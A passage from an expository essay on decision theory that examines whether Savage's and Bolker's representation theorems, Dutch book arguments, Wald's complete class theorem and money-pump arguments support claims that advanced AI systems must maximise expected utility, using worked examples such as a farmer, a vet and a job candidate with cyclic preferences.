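Savage's postulates don't exclude the second explanation. P3 requires the farmer to rank outcomes in the same order in both kinds of summer, which she does, but it doesn't require the differences between outcomes to matter equally in both. The theorem gives a unique probability only if we also assume that an outcome's utility is the same in every state.

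Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane point out in *State-Dependent Utilities* that the probability therefore depends on which outcomes we treat as constant in value. Suppose a trader values money in proportion to its amount, and a pound will buy one dollar if the government survives a vote but four dollars if it falls. She will pay 50p for a ticket worth £1 if the government survives, and the same for one worth £1 if it falls. If we treat the pound as constant in value, her probability that the government survives is 0.5. But she will pay 50p for a ticket worth $1 if the government survives, and only 12.5p for one worth $1 if it falls, because a dollar will then be worth 25p. If we treat the dollar as constant in value, her probability that the government survives is 0.8.

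Wakker and Zank (1999), in *State Dependent Expected Utility for Savage's State Space*, show that dropping P4 from Savage's system allows utility to vary with the state. Schervish and colleagues prove that a unique state-dependent utility can be recovered without assuming that any prize has constant value, if we add hypothetical acts in which a separate experiment determines both the prize and the state. The farmer would then need preferences about gambles that decide what the summer will be like, as well as about bets on a summer she can't control, so her ordinary choices are still not enough to reveal her beliefs.

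### Preferences over propositions

Jeffrey's theory does not separate acts, states and outcomes. The agent has preferences between propositions, such as "it rains tomorrow" or "I quit smoking", and an act is a proposition that the agent can make true. The desirability of a proposition p is the average desirability of the different ways in which it could be true, weighted by how likely each is if p is true:

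Des(p) = Des(p₁)P(p₁ | p) + … + Des(pₙ)P(pₙ | p)

Suppose the smoker assigns a desirability of 10 to a long life with smoking and 9 to a long life without it. Dying young has a desirability of 2 if she smokes and 1 if she doesn't. She thinks her chance of a long life is 0.5 if she smokes and 0.8 if she quits. The desirability of smoking is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6, and that of quitting is 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 1 = 7.4, so she prefers to quit. The theorist doesn't need to find states that the smoker's choice leaves unaffected. The agent also doesn't need preferences over impossible combinations, because the theory includes only propositions the agent thinks could be true.

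Bolker proved that preferences fit this formula for some desirability and probability functions if they are complete, transitive and continuous, the propositions can always be divided further, and two more axioms hold. The first, averaging, requires that if p and q can't both be true, the agent ranks "p or q" between them, or level with both if it is indifferent between them. For example, learning that a letter contains either a job offer or a rejection is better news than learning that it contains a rejection, but worse than learning that it contains an offer.

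The other axiom, impartiality, provides a test of whether someone considers two propositions equally likely. Suppose a spinner gives a mug if it lands on red, an identical mug if it lands on blue, and a bicycle if it lands on green. Someone indifferent between learning "red or green" and learning "blue or green" must think red and blue equally likely. If she thought red more likely, "blue or green" would give her a better chance of the bicycle. Impartiality requires the test to give the same result whatever prize replaces the bicycle, as long as it is better or worse than a mug. Jeffrey admitted that this axiom "is there because we need it".

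The theory avoids several of Savage's assumptions, but usually does not give a unique probability. A football fan's preferences about the result of a match, for example, fit both of these sets of numbers:

| Result | Probability | Desirability | Other probability | Other desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win | 0.25 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.625 |
| Draw | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Loss | 0.25 | −1 | 0.1 | −2.5 |

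To get the second set, we multiply each probability by 1 + 0.6 × the desirability, and divide the desirability by the same amount. "Win or draw" then has a desirability of about 0.33 on the first set and 0.28 on the second, and "draw or loss" has about −0.33 on the first and −0.42 on the second. Both sets rank all the results and combinations of results in the same order. But on the first set the fan thinks a win and a loss are equally likely, while on the second she thinks a win is four times as likely as a loss.

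This kind of disagreement is unavoidable. Steele and Stefánsson (2020), in *Notes to Decision Theory*, explain that in Bolker's setting, two probability functions that put all propositions in the same order of likelihood are identical. So we could find the right one by asking the fan which propositions she thinks more likely, but then we would not be recovering her beliefs from her preferences alone. But the probability function is unique if desirability has neither an upper nor a lower limit, because the method used in the table would then make some probabilities negative.

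### Whether the numbers describe a mind

Even if only one probability function fits, the agent's degrees of belief may not be probabilities at all. Meacham and Weisberg show this by replacing each probability p below 1 with 1/(1−p) − 2. A probability of 0.5 becomes 0, 0.8 becomes 3, and 0.2 becomes −0.75. These numbers break the rules of probability but rank events in the same order. A different rule for combining them would lead to the same choices, as with the raffle player's utilities.

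The philosopher Lyle Zynda discussed such alternatives in 2000 and concluded that only what they have in common is real. On his view, someone can think rain more likely than snow, but there is no fact about how much more likely she thinks it. Meacham and Weisberg object that this loses too much. They point out that people decide at once whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien, but take longer to choose between Bush being an alien and Dick Cheney being one. A natural explanation is that the difference in confidence is much larger in the first case.

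Holmes is a harder case, because the blow to his head changed his beliefs and desires but not his preferences. To infer an agent's beliefs and desires from its preferences, we have to assume that those beliefs and desires are the probabilities and utilities in the theorem. Easwaran (2014) notes in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* that nothing in the theorems indicates that the probabilities must match the agent's degrees of belief.

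A functionalist can reply that a belief or desire is whatever state plays a certain role in producing behaviour. If that role is only to determine preferences, anyone whose preferences fit a probability and utility function has the corresponding beliefs and desires, and Holmes still wants to keep Irene Adler safe. But beliefs seem to have other roles. Meacham and Weisberg mention people who know cockroaches are harmless but would sooner leave the room than brush one off a desk. If the functionalist includes links to fear, perception and memory, the view becomes more plausible, but choices alone no longer determine what someone believes.

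The farmer is also a problem for the narrower version of functionalism, because her choices fit a 0.5 chance of a wet summer and a 0.2 chance equally well, although these seem to be different beliefs. If satisfying the axioms is enough for an agent to have the relevant beliefs and desires, the claim that such an agent maximises expected utility is true by definition.

### Whether Savage's theorem avoids completeness

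Some commentators on Yudkowsky's essay argue that critics are wrong to focus on von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which takes the agent's probabilities as given. They think theorems that derive the probabilities, such as Savage's, are a better foundation for the argument from coherence. This answers the complaint about probabilities, but Savage's axiom P1 still requires complete and transitive preferences, which any agent with a utility function must have. Bolker's theorem also assumes completeness and transitivity.

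Savage's theorem requires more completeness than von Neumann and Morgenstern's. Someone with a preferential gap between a nursing job and an orchestra job violates P1, because the theorem includes a constant act for each job. Someone who can rank every prize but has no view about how likely a drought in Peru next year is compared with a change of government in Norway also violates P1, because she has a preferential gap between staking a prize on the drought and staking it on the change of government.

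Baccelli and Hartmann prove an equivalence between Savage's postulates and case-by-case reasoning. They assume P1, which requires complete preferences, so their result doesn't derive the theorem from the avoidance of dominated strategies alone, and it can't give an agent with gaps in its preferences a reason to fill them. Savage's proof, like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, involves no trades or losses.

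## Dutch books and the complete class theorem

Writers on AI also cite two results that, unlike the representation theorems, involve losses. Dutch book theorems concern bettors who lose money however things turn out. Wald's complete class theorem concerns decision-makers who pass up an option that is never worse for them than the one they choose, and sometimes better.

### De Finetti's theorem

An agent's credence in a claim is how strongly it believes the claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and a credence of 0.6 that it won't. If it bets at prices that match its credences, it pays 60 cents for a ticket that returns $1 if it rains, and another 60 cents for a ticket that returns $1 if it doesn't. It spends $1.20 and gets back $1, so it loses 20 cents whatever the weather. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book.

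The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti worked out in the 1930s which credences have this weakness. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews 2026) states his theorem for any finite list of events. The agent has a credence p(E) in each event E, and a bookmaker picks a stake b for each one. The agent gains b × (1 − p(E)) if E happens and loses b × p(E) if it doesn't. If b is negative, the agent is selling the ticket instead of buying it. The bookmaker can find stakes that make the agent lose in every possible case if and only if the agent's credences break the rules of probability. Those rules are that no credence is below 0, a certain truth has a credence of 1, and the credence that one of two incompatible events will happen is the sum of the credences in each.

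To see why breaking the rules leads to a loss, suppose an agent has a credence of 0.3 that Ann will win a race, 0.4 that Ben will, and only 0.6 that one of them will. The bookmaker sells it a ticket on Ann and a ticket on Ben for a total of 70 cents, and buys from it a ticket on "Ann or Ben" for 60 cents. If either runner wins, the agent collects a dollar and owes a dollar, so it loses 10 cents whoever wins the race. If its credence in "Ann or Ben" had been 0.8, the bookmaker would have reversed all three trades. The examples for the other rules are simpler. An agent with a credence of 0.9 in a certain truth will sell a ticket on it for 90 cents and then have to pay out a dollar, and an agent with a negative credence in something will pay someone to take a ticket on it.

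The converse is that credences which obey the rules of probability are not open to a Dutch book, and *Dutch book arguments and consistency* notes that this is easy to prove using expectations. If we weight the possible results of a bet by the agent's credences, the average gain is zero, because the agent chose the price that makes it zero. The average gain from any collection of such bets is therefore also zero, which would be impossible if every result were a loss. Without the converse, a Dutch book would not be evidence of a fault, since an agent might be open to one whatever its credences were.

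Andrews uses the largest sure loss per dollar staked to measure how badly credences break the rules of probability. The loss is 10 cents for credences of 0.6 in both a claim and its negation, and 1 cent for credences of 0.51 in both, the example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*. He proposes the measure as a test for language models because an examiner can calculate it from a model's answers without waiting for the outcomes. Inaccurate credences can also pass the test. A forecaster in the Sahara who every day gives rain a probability of 0.95 and no rain 0.05 has a sure loss of zero.

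### What the bets show

*The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) divides Dutch book arguments into three premises, only one of which is a theorem. The theorem is about betting prices, so to reach a conclusion about how an agent ought to think, we also have to assume that its prices reflect its credences and that credences are faulty if they leave the agent open to a sure loss.

The prices an agent will pay for bets match its credences only if it values money linearly, so that each extra dollar matters as much as the one before. Suppose a cautious agent has a credence of 0.5 in rain and 0.5 in no rain, but will pay only $4,500 for a ticket that pays $10,000 if it rains, and the same for a ticket that pays $10,000 if it doesn't. If we took its prices as its credences, we would get 0.45 and 0.45, which sum to 0.9, and wrongly conclude that its credences are incoherent. A defender of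 the Dutch book argument can reply that the stakes should be a few cents, which nearly everyone values linearly, or that the tickets should pay out in utility instead of money. The second reply doesn't help the argument from coherence, because it assumes that the agent already has a utility function.

The theorem also assumes that the agent values each bet separately and then adds up the results. An agent with credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain might buy the ticket on rain for 60 cents, notice that the two tickets together would return exactly a dollar, and refuse to pay more than 40 cents for the second. Many things are not worth the sum of their parts; a left shoe, for example, is worth little without the right one. So a critic can say that the argument assumes the values of bets are additive and then derives additivity as a rule about beliefs.

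People also object that few bookmakers seek out incoherent customers, and that anyone who meets one can decline to bet. *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* (Levy, 2014) quotes the philosopher David Lewis's answer to both objections. Lewis agreed that such bookmakers are rare but thought this was irrelevant. On his view, an agent open to a Dutch book has "two contradictory opinions about the expected value of the very same transaction". The agent in the example values the pair of tickets at $1.20 when it prices them separately, and at $1 when it sees that together they always return a dollar. These valuations contradict each other even if nobody offers the agent a bet, and refusing to trade hides the contradiction without removing it.

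Lewis's reply is good if we grant that a pair of bets is worth the sum of its parts. Someone who denies this has only one opinion about the pair, that it is worth a dollar. The reply also concerns rationality, so it gives little support to a forecast about machines. If bookmakers are irrelevant to the argument, a system could keep its contradictory opinions for years without losing money on them, and competition would not eliminate it.

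A version for updating, also due to Lewis, adds that an agent should plan to revise its credences by conditionalisation, which means that after learning B, its credence in A should equal its old credence in "A and B" divided by its old credence in B. This version needs bets at different times. *Dutch book arguments and consistency* credits Ian Hacking with the 1967 observation that an agent who updates differently is still safe from ordinary Dutch books, provided its new credences are probabilities. In an example from Talbott's *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology* (2008), such an agent makes two bets and later a third, and loses 2 cents whatever happens. The theorems behind such examples also need assumptions about what evidence the agent might receive, as Dmitri Gallow notes in a 2019 abstract on PhilArchive.

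Neither version restricts which outcomes the agent prefers, beyond assuming that it prefers more money to less. Omohundro's driver could have flawless credences about traffic, weather and the price of petrol, and still have circular preferences. Someone who can't rank a nursing job against an orchestra job may still have good probabilities for how each would turn out. No utility function can represent either person's preferences. A Dutch book theorem therefore constrains an agent's credences, but it can't show that the agent maximises expected utility.

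### Wald's theorem

Abraham Wald, who founded statistical decision theory in the 1940s, studied people who have to act without knowing which of several states the world is in. They may see some data first. A decision rule specifies what to do for each possible set of data, and each action has a numerical loss in each state. A rule's expected loss in a state is its average loss over the data possible in that state.

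Suppose a vet is treating a dog whose infection is either bacterial or fungal, and she measures loss in days of illness. The right drug cures the dog at once, while the wrong one leaves it ill for four days. If a laboratory test identifies either infection correctly three times out of four, the rule "give whichever drug the test indicates" has an expected loss of 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 4 = 1 day, whichever infection the dog has.

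Now suppose she has no test, so each rule is simply a choice of treatment:

| Rule | Loss if bacterial | Loss if fungal |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic | 0 | 4 |
| Antifungal | 4 | 0 |
| Half doses of both | 3 | 3 |
| Toss a coin between antibiotic and antifungal | 2 | 2 |

One rule dominates another if its expected loss is no higher in any state and lower in at least one. A rule is admissible if no available rule dominates it. Tossing a coin dominates giving half doses, so half doses are inadmissible. The other three rules are admissible, because any change that lowers expected loss in one state raises it in the other.

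The vet could also choose by assigning a probability to each state in advance. Statisticians call these probabilities a prior. A rule is a Bayes rule for that prior if no other rule has a lower average loss, weighting each state by its prior probability. (This is not directly related to Bayes' theorem, which is about updating.) If q is her probability that the infection is bacterial, the antibiotic has an average loss of 4(1 − q), the antifungal 4q, and half doses 3. Half doses could be best only if 4(1 − q) and 4q were both at least 3, which would require q to be both at most 1/4 and at least 3/4. That is impossible, so no prior makes half doses the best choice.

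*Statistical Decision Theory* (Rougier, 2015) gives a version of Wald's theorem for a finite number of states and actions. In this version, a rule is admissible if and only if it is a Bayes rule for some prior that gives every state a positive probability. The theorem is named after the complete class, a set of rules that contains a better alternative to every rule outside it.

### The proof by a supporting line

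A Bayes rule is admissible if its prior gives every state positive weight. If some other rule dominated it, that rule would have a lower loss in at least one state and a higher loss in none. Since every state has positive weight, the other rule would also have a lower average loss, and the first could not have been a Bayes rule.

For the other direction, we can plot each rule as a point, with its loss in the bacterial state on the horizontal axis and its loss in the fungal state on the vertical axis. Randomising between two rules gives a point on the line between them, so the vet's options fill a triangle with corners at (0, 4), (4, 0) and (3, 3). One point dominates another if it is further left without being higher, or lower without being further right. The admissible rules therefore lie along the lower-left edge, which runs from (0, 4) to (4, 0) and passes through the coin toss at (2,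 2).

For a prior q, all points with the same average loss c lie on the line qx + (1 − q)y = c, whose slope depends only on q. Moving the line down and to the left lowers c. So a rule is a Bayes rule if, for some prior, the line through its point has no part of the triangle below it. Mathematicians call this a supporting line.

The points that would dominate an admissible point fill the quarter of the plane below it and to its left, and none of them is in the triangle. A straight line can separate any two regions that don't overlap and have no dents or holes. Here the line passes through the admissible point, with the quarter-plane on one side and the triangle on the other, so it can't slope upwards. We can therefore write it as ax + by = c with neither a nor b negative, and dividing both by their sum gives the prior. For the coin toss, the line is x + y = 4 and the prior gives heads and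 tails probability 1/2 each. With more than two states, a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent replaces the line.

### When the equivalence holds

If the separating line is vertical or horizontal, the prior gives one state a probability of zero. When the region is a polygon, we can always tilt the line slightly around an admissible corner so that both probabilities are positive. Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser (2021), in *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals*, quote a classical theorem that extends this result to any finite number of states, provided that all the available rules are mixtures of the same finite set of basic rules.

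With infinitely many basic rules, the edge may be curved and leave no room to tilt. Suppose the vet can give any blend of the two drugs. If a share t of the blend is antifungal, her loss is t² if the infection is bacterial and (1 − t)² if it is fungal. If she gives a bacterial infection prior probability q, the best share is 1 − q. Giving the antibiotic alone is admissible, because every other blend has a positive loss if the infection is bacterial. But it is the best choice only if q = 1, when she gives a fungal infection zero probability.

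Priors like that one don't guarantee admissibility. If the vet is certain the infection is bacterial, she will be indifferent between the antibiotic and another brand that works equally well on bacteria but makes fungal infections last seven days. Both are Bayes rules for her prior, but the original antibiotic dominates the other brand.

Writers on AI sometimes state the theorem as an "if and only if" with a prior that is positive everywhere, but omit the condition that makes this correct. Rougier uses the same form but states explicitly that the sets are finite. Duanmu and Roy (2016), in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*, say more cautiously that, with finitely many states, a Bayes rule is admissible if its prior is positive everywhere, and an admissible rule is a Bayes rule for some prior.

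With infinitely many states, even the cautious version can fail. Suppose a surveyor estimates a position on an endless line from one reading, her instrument's errors follow a bell curve, and her loss is the square of her error. Reporting the reading is admissible, but Duanmu and Roy note that it is not a Bayes rule for any prior. It would be the natural choice for someone who thought every position equally likely, but no probability distribution can be spread evenly over an endless line. Duanmu and colleagues restore the link between admissible rules and Bayes rules by allowing priors to include infinitesimals, which are greater than zero but smaller than any positive real number.

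For an agent with finitely many options, these complications hardly matter. A more practical problem is that knowing a rule is inadmissible doesn't tell anyone what to do instead. If the vet switches from half doses to the antibiotic, she moves from an inadmissible rule to an admissible one, but she will be worse off if the infection is fungal. Rougier points out that statisticians sometimes keep using an inadmissible rule because they don't know which rule dominates it. An AI system could be in the same position in any problem too large for it to search.

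### What the losses assume

Wald's theorem comes closer than a Dutch book theorem to what the argument from coherence requires, since it connects avoiding dominated strategies to maximising an expected value. But it starts with a number for every action in every state, which assumes that the vet's preferences within each state are complete and transitive. If she could not rank a longer illness against a painful injection, she would have no single loss to enter in the table.

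It must also make sense to average the losses. The vet's coin toss leads to either zero or four days of illness, which the table scores as two days. Suppose she thinks long illnesses are disproportionately bad, and scores each result by the cube of the number of days. Half doses now have a loss of 27 in each state, and either drug alone has a loss of 0 or 64, so the coin toss has an average loss of 32. It no longer dominates half doses, which are now the best choice for an even prior. Whether half doses are a mistake therefore depends on her attitude to risks with known chances, and Wald's theorem takes that attitude as given. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, including independence, would justify scoring a gamble by its average.

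The theorem supplies only the prior, and even that may not describe what the vet believes. Her choice, like the farmer's bets on a wet summer, fits different probabilities depending on how much a loss matters in each state. If she counts each day of a fungal infection as three, because it is dangerous to other animals, the same rules still dominate the same alternatives. But the coin toss is now a Bayes rule only for a prior of 3/4 on a bacterial infection, rather than 1/2.

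### Whether it is the central coherence theorem

Some people still regard the complete class theorem as the best foundation for the argument. The online essay *Complete Class* describes it as a "more purely consequentialist foundation" for decision theory than von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms or Dutch books. This is right in one respect, because an agent may see no reason to obey an axiom, but it is hard to defend a rule when another does at least as well in every state and better in some.

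One of the commentators who prefer theorems that derive probabilities even doubts that von Neumann and Morgenstern's result should count as a coherence theorem. On this view, the main coherence theorems are Wald's, Savage's and their relatives, which show, roughly, that a system either acts like an expected-utility maximiser under some probabilistic model or throws away resources. The commentator's examples include living cells, which presumably use energy efficiently. An observer can say a cell prefers one condition to another if it uses energy to get from the second to the first.

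We can apply the theorem to energy because amounts of energy are numbers. If there are several resources, we can put them on the axes in place of the states. For a system that wastes neither energy nor time, the supporting line then gives a rate of exchange between the two, much as consistent trades would have given Alice a rate between apples and oranges. But this rate applies only at the point the system has chosen. It doesn't show that the system could rank every other combination of energy and time, or that it would use the same rate in its next decision.

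The commentator admits that the theorems assume that resources exist and that the system wants them, and that further argument is needed to show this holds for powerful agents. The commentator also acknowledges that an idealised financial market wastes nothing, even though in general no single utility function describes it. The commentator concludes that the case for expected utility rests on many results that support similar conclusions, and that the "real" coherence theorem has yet to be discovered.

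Another reader of the essay objects that Wald's theorem is circular as a foundation for probability. Yudkowsky wanted to explain why an agent should represent uncertainty with real-valued probabilities. But the theorem already measures losses in real numbers and lets the agent mix its rules in real-numbered proportions, so it is unsurprising that the weights on the states are real too. The surveyor's problem suggests that this assumption matters, because the link between admissible rules and priors in that problem depends on which numbers we allow. The reader recommends Savage's theorem instead, which derives real-valued probabilities rather than assuming them.

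Savage's theorem, like Wald's, assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. Some writers have tried to justify completeness by arguing that an agent with incomplete preferences would do better to complete them through trade. The usual argument for transitivity is the money pump.

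## An agent whose preferences run in a circle

In an example from Gustafsson, set in 1955, a candidate for a university job compares three contracts. Contract A would make her a full professor at $5,000 a year, B an associate professor at $5,500, and C an assistant professor at $6,000. When two salaries are only $500 apart, she cares more about rank, so she prefers A to B and B to C. But A and C are $1,000 apart, and she would accept the lower rank for that much more money, so she prefers C to A.

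She holds contract A. The dean offers to replace it with C for $20, and she pays. He then offers her B for another $20, and she pays again. Finally he offers her A back for $20 more, and she accepts. She now has the contract she started with and $60 less, and the dean can make the same three offers again.

### Why transitivity matters

The candidate's preferences violate transitivity, the principle that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. This causes her three separate problems: she may have no best option, no utility function can represent her preferences, and the dean can take her money.

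Suppose the dean offers her all three contracts at once and lets her take one. Whichever she picks, she would rather have another, so the menu has no best option. But an agent can violate transitivity and still have a best option, as long as its preferences are acyclic, which means that no chain of strict preferences leads back to its starting point. Suppose such an agent starts with any option on a finite menu and keeps switching to one it strictly prefers. It never returns to an option it has left, since that would complete a cycle. Because the menu is finite, the agent must eventually reach an option with no strictly preferred alternative. If its preferences are also complete, it weakly prefers that option to everything else on the menu.

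A utility function requires full transitivity, so neither the candidate nor Omohundro's driver can have one. Someone who is indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, but strictly prefers A to C can't have one either, because it would have to give A the same number as C and also a higher one. She can still find a best option in any finite menu, because her strict preferences are acyclic.

An agent may also be able to choose sensibly when no option is best. In *Money Pump with Foresight*, Rabinowicz treats preferences as judgements about what to choose from a pair, and points out that these don't settle what to choose from three options. He calls a cycle benign if the agent still regards some options as worth choosing when all are available, and vicious if it doesn't. The candidate might say that any of the three contracts will do if all are on the desk. If her cycle is benign, the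 main argument against it is that she can be exploited.

### Four ways of choosing

In a simpler version of the dean's scheme, he charges only for the last trade. He offers to exchange A for C, then C for B, then B for A−, which is contract A with $20 less, and he stops as soon as the candidate refuses. She prefers A− to B, because the professorship is worth more than $20 to her, and she prefers C to A−. Whether she loses money depends on how she makes a series of decisions.

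A myopic chooser treats each choice as if it were her last. She takes C, then B, then A−, and ends up with the contract she started with, minus the $20 she paid.

A naive chooser considers every outcome she could reach, picks one she finds acceptable, and sets out towards it without asking whether she will later want to change course. She can rule out A−, which is A at a cost, but she may find A, B and C all acceptable. If she aims for B, she accepts the first two trades. By then she can no longer get A, and in a choice between B and A− she takes A−. So she too can lose $20.

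A sophisticated chooser uses backward induction, predicting what she would choose at each later step before she chooses now. At the third offer she would take A− over B, so accepting the second offer would lead to A−. Refusing it would leave her with C, which she prefers, so she would refuse. Accepting the first offer would therefore lead to C, and refusing it would leave her with A. She accepts, stops at C, and has paid nothing. Even if the dean charges $20 for each trade, she pays only once, for a contract she prefers to the one she had.

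A resolute chooser also picks an acceptable outcome at the start, but then sticks to her plan even when she would otherwise have chosen differently. If she plans to get B, she accepts two trades and then refuses the third, although she would have taken A− without the plan. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended this way of choosing.

Because the sophisticated chooser escapes, many philosophers concluded that foresight protects an agent from money pumps. Hiding the later offers from the candidate would not show that anything is wrong with her preferences, since anyone can lose to an opponent who knows more. To show that, the dean has to announce the whole series of offers in advance and still make her pay.

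### The Upfront Money Pump

Rabinowicz discovered in 1997 that the dean can do this by making exactly three offers and repeating any that the candidate refuses. She will accept whatever trade is available at the last offer, because nothing follows it. Working backwards, she finds that she would also accept the second offer, whatever she did at the first. So if she refuses the first offer, she will make two trades and end with B, and if she accepts it, she will make three and end with A−. She prefers A− to B, so she accepts all three offers.

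Her reasoning relies on a prediction about what she would do after refusing the first offer. But if backward induction is correct, refusing that offer is irrational, so she has to trust herself to choose rationally just after failing to do so. One irrational refusal might be an isolated mistake, but Dougherty notes in *A Deluxe Money Pump* that backward induction also requires a prediction about what she would do after two in a row. By then she might reasonably suspect that she is disposed to choose badly.

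Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoid the problem by putting the bad trade first. The candidate again starts with A, and the series now ends as soon as she accepts an offer:

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses | Where refusing leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A− | She gets offer 2 | B |
| 2 | B | She gets offer 3 | C |
| 3 | C | She keeps A | A |

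At the third offer, she would choose C over A. At the second, she would therefore be choosing between B now and C later, and would take B. At the first, she is therefore choosing between A− now and B later. She prefers A−, so she pays the dean $20 to keep a contract she could have kept for free by refusing all three offers.

By backward induction, the candidate should accept each offer she faces, and accepting ends the series. The proof therefore needs to assume only that she stays rational, and trusts herself to, as long as she has made no irrational choice so far. Suppose it were rational to refuse both the first and the second offer. She would then reach the third offer having chosen rationally, and would take C. But she could have predicted this at the second offer, so she would have been turning down B to get C, which is irrational. So if refusing the first offer is rational, she will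 accept B at the second. But she can predict this too, so in refusing the first offer she would be turning down A− to get B, which is also irrational. Refusing the first offer therefore can't be rational.

The same proof fails for repeated offers. In that case, the recommended first step is a trade with more offers after it, and if that trade were irrational, we could not use the assumption to infer how she would choose next.

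Gustafsson and Rabinowicz also describe a ruinous version. If the candidate will always pay one more cent to move to a contract she prefers, the dean can prepare a list of about a hundred million offers, each a cent cheaper than the one before, and she will pay $1,000,000.02 at the first offer. But this requires her to rank the contracts the same way when she is a million dollars poorer, which is hard to believe of someone earning $5,000 a year.

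### Pumps without backward induction

Dougherty gives a different scheme, in which Jones prefers strawberry ice cream to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate. She owns a pint of each. A seller offers her strawberry for her vanilla and a small fee, then chocolate for strawberry, then vanilla for chocolate. She prefers to accept each trade whatever she does about the other two, so she doesn't need to predict her own choices. After all three trades, she has a pint of each again but less money.

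This works only if her preferences between flavours don't depend on how much of each she already has, and if accepting one trade doesn't cause her to accept the others. If it did, she would really be choosing between making all three trades and making none. The scheme doesn't apply to the candidate, who can't hold three professorships at once.

In another version, by John Cantwell, the candidate first chooses one of three pairs of contracts: A− or B, B− or C, and C− or A. A minus sign again means a small charge. In each pair she prefers the contract with the charge, so whichever pair she chooses, she pays for a contract she could have had for free from another pair. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz don't count this as exploitation, since she might end up with C−, which she prefers to the contract she started with. But her strategy is still dominated, which is what matters for the argument from coherence.

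Gustafsson requires exploitation and not just a missed benefit, because even an agent that maximises expected utility sometimes has to pass up a free gain. Suppose someone can accept larger and larger sums of money in an endless series of offers, and loses everything, plus a fee, if she never stops. Wherever she stops, she could have had more by stopping later. A claim that rational agents never pursue dominated strategies therefore needs to exclude some infinite sets of options.

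### What the Upfront Money Pump assumes

As in Yudkowsky's pizza example, the candidate must be willing to give up some money, or something else she cares about, for any option she strictly prefers. Gustafsson suggests that if even one cent were too much, the dean could instead ask her to accept a small chance of losing a cent.

The argument also assumes decision-tree separability, the principle that what is rational at a point in a decision tree depends only on what can still be reached from there. The candidate can remember the offers she has refused, but they don't affect what it is rational for her to choose now. So when she works backwards, she treats the third offer as a simple choice between C and A.

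Two further assumptions lead from her loss to the conclusion that her preferences are irrational. The first is that it is irrational to knowingly pay for something you could have kept for free. The second is that if a set of preferences forces an agent to act irrationally in even one possible situation, those preferences are irrational in every situation. Gustafsson's argument therefore doesn't depend on how likely the candidate is to meet such a dean, and he says he isn't trying to show that cyclic preferences are likely to have bad effects.

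Forecasts about AI systems have to account for this likelihood, since competition removes only the cycles that other agents find and exploit. We would need to measure current systems to learn whether they have such cycles. A system that repaired itself, as Omohundro imagined, could remove the weakness by changing either its preferences or how it chooses.

### Resolute choice

A resolute candidate can refuse all three offers in the Upfront Money Pump and leave with A. At the third offer she has to turn down C, which she prefers to A, because taking it was not part of her plan. She made the plan when the alternative was to pay for A, and that alternative is no longer available, so she violates decision-tree separability by sticking to it.

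Gustafsson replies that if she still prefers C at the third offer, all things considered, then it is irrational for her to turn it down and take A. The plan may have been a good way of getting what she wanted when she made it, but at that point she can do better by abandoning it.

Perhaps making the plan changed her preferences, so that she now prefers A to C and no longer has a cycle. Gustafsson counts this as a success for his argument, which was meant to show that something was wrong with the cycle, not that she would keep losing money.

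Or perhaps the plan makes her unable to accept C. But binding herself in this way is an extra option, which the dean's scheme did not include. If we add it, we can also make it so expensive that she would rather not use it.

Finally, she might care about keeping to her plans, or about not being exploited. She is then really choosing between "C, having broken my plan" and "A, having kept it". If options could be redescribed in this way without limit, any behaviour would be consistent, so Gustafsson restricts what it is rational to care about. He argues that a past decision is not in itself a reason to do anything, and that a lost chance to keep A for free is a sunk cost.

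The first of these replies is the easiest to resist. A resolute policy leads to A and a sophisticated one to A−, the same contract with $20 less, so the resolute policy does better by the candidate's own preferences. Gustafsson judges each choice by what the candidate prefers when she makes it, whereas McClennen judges the whole policy by its outcome. Rabinowicz takes a position between them. He thinks a resolute agent still faces the original problem, since she could abandon her plan at each step, but he regards her self-control as desirable rather than rationally required. He also notes that it helps only if her cycle is benign, because otherwise she has no acceptable outcome to plan for.

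A resolute agent with a benign cycle avoids the loss in the Upfront Money Pump even though it has no utility function. So the first step of the argument from coherence needs the extra premise that the agent's choices are separable. Gustafsson gives reasons to think that a rational agent's choices would be separable, but those reasons don't rule out building a program that sticks to its plans.

### Indifference that doesn't carry over

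An agent's preferences can be intransitive without running in a circle. Gustafsson describes a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three. She can taste the difference between one and three, and prefers three. If taste is all she cares about, she is indifferent between one lump and two, and between two and three. (If she preferred less sugar whenever she couldn't taste the difference, she would have a full cycle like the candidate's.)

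A waiter could swap the coffee drinker's three-lump cup for one with two lumps, swap that for one with a single lump, and then charge her to return to three. But her preferences permit the first two swaps without requiring them, so she can refuse both and lose nothing by her own standards. This pump is non-forcing. In a forcing pump, such as the Upfront Money Pump, the agent's preferences require each losing step. The Upfront Money Pump doesn't work on the coffee drinker. Suppose she has three lumps, and the waiter offers to let her keep them for a fee, then offers one lump, then two. She can refuse the fee and the single lump, and she doesn't mind whether she ends up with two lumps or three.

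One way to strengthen the case against her is to use small payments to break the ties. Suppose three lumps are worth at least threepence more to her than one. If a penny is enough to break a tie, she prefers:

- one lump to two lumps with a penny charge;
- two lumps with a penny charge to three lumps with a twopenny charge;
- three lumps with a twopenny charge to one lump.

This is a cycle of strict preferences, so the Upfront Money Pump now works. But the assumption about pennies is a special case of transitivity. Someone might be indifferent between a free trip to Austin and a free trip to Boston, and stay indifferent if the Boston trip costs a dollar. Gustafsson answers that this indifference behaves like a preferential gap, and that he can use his pump for preferential gaps against it.

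His other method uses gambles. A spinner lands on red, blue or green, and the coffee drinker gets the number of lumps shown:

| Gamble | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 1 | 2 |
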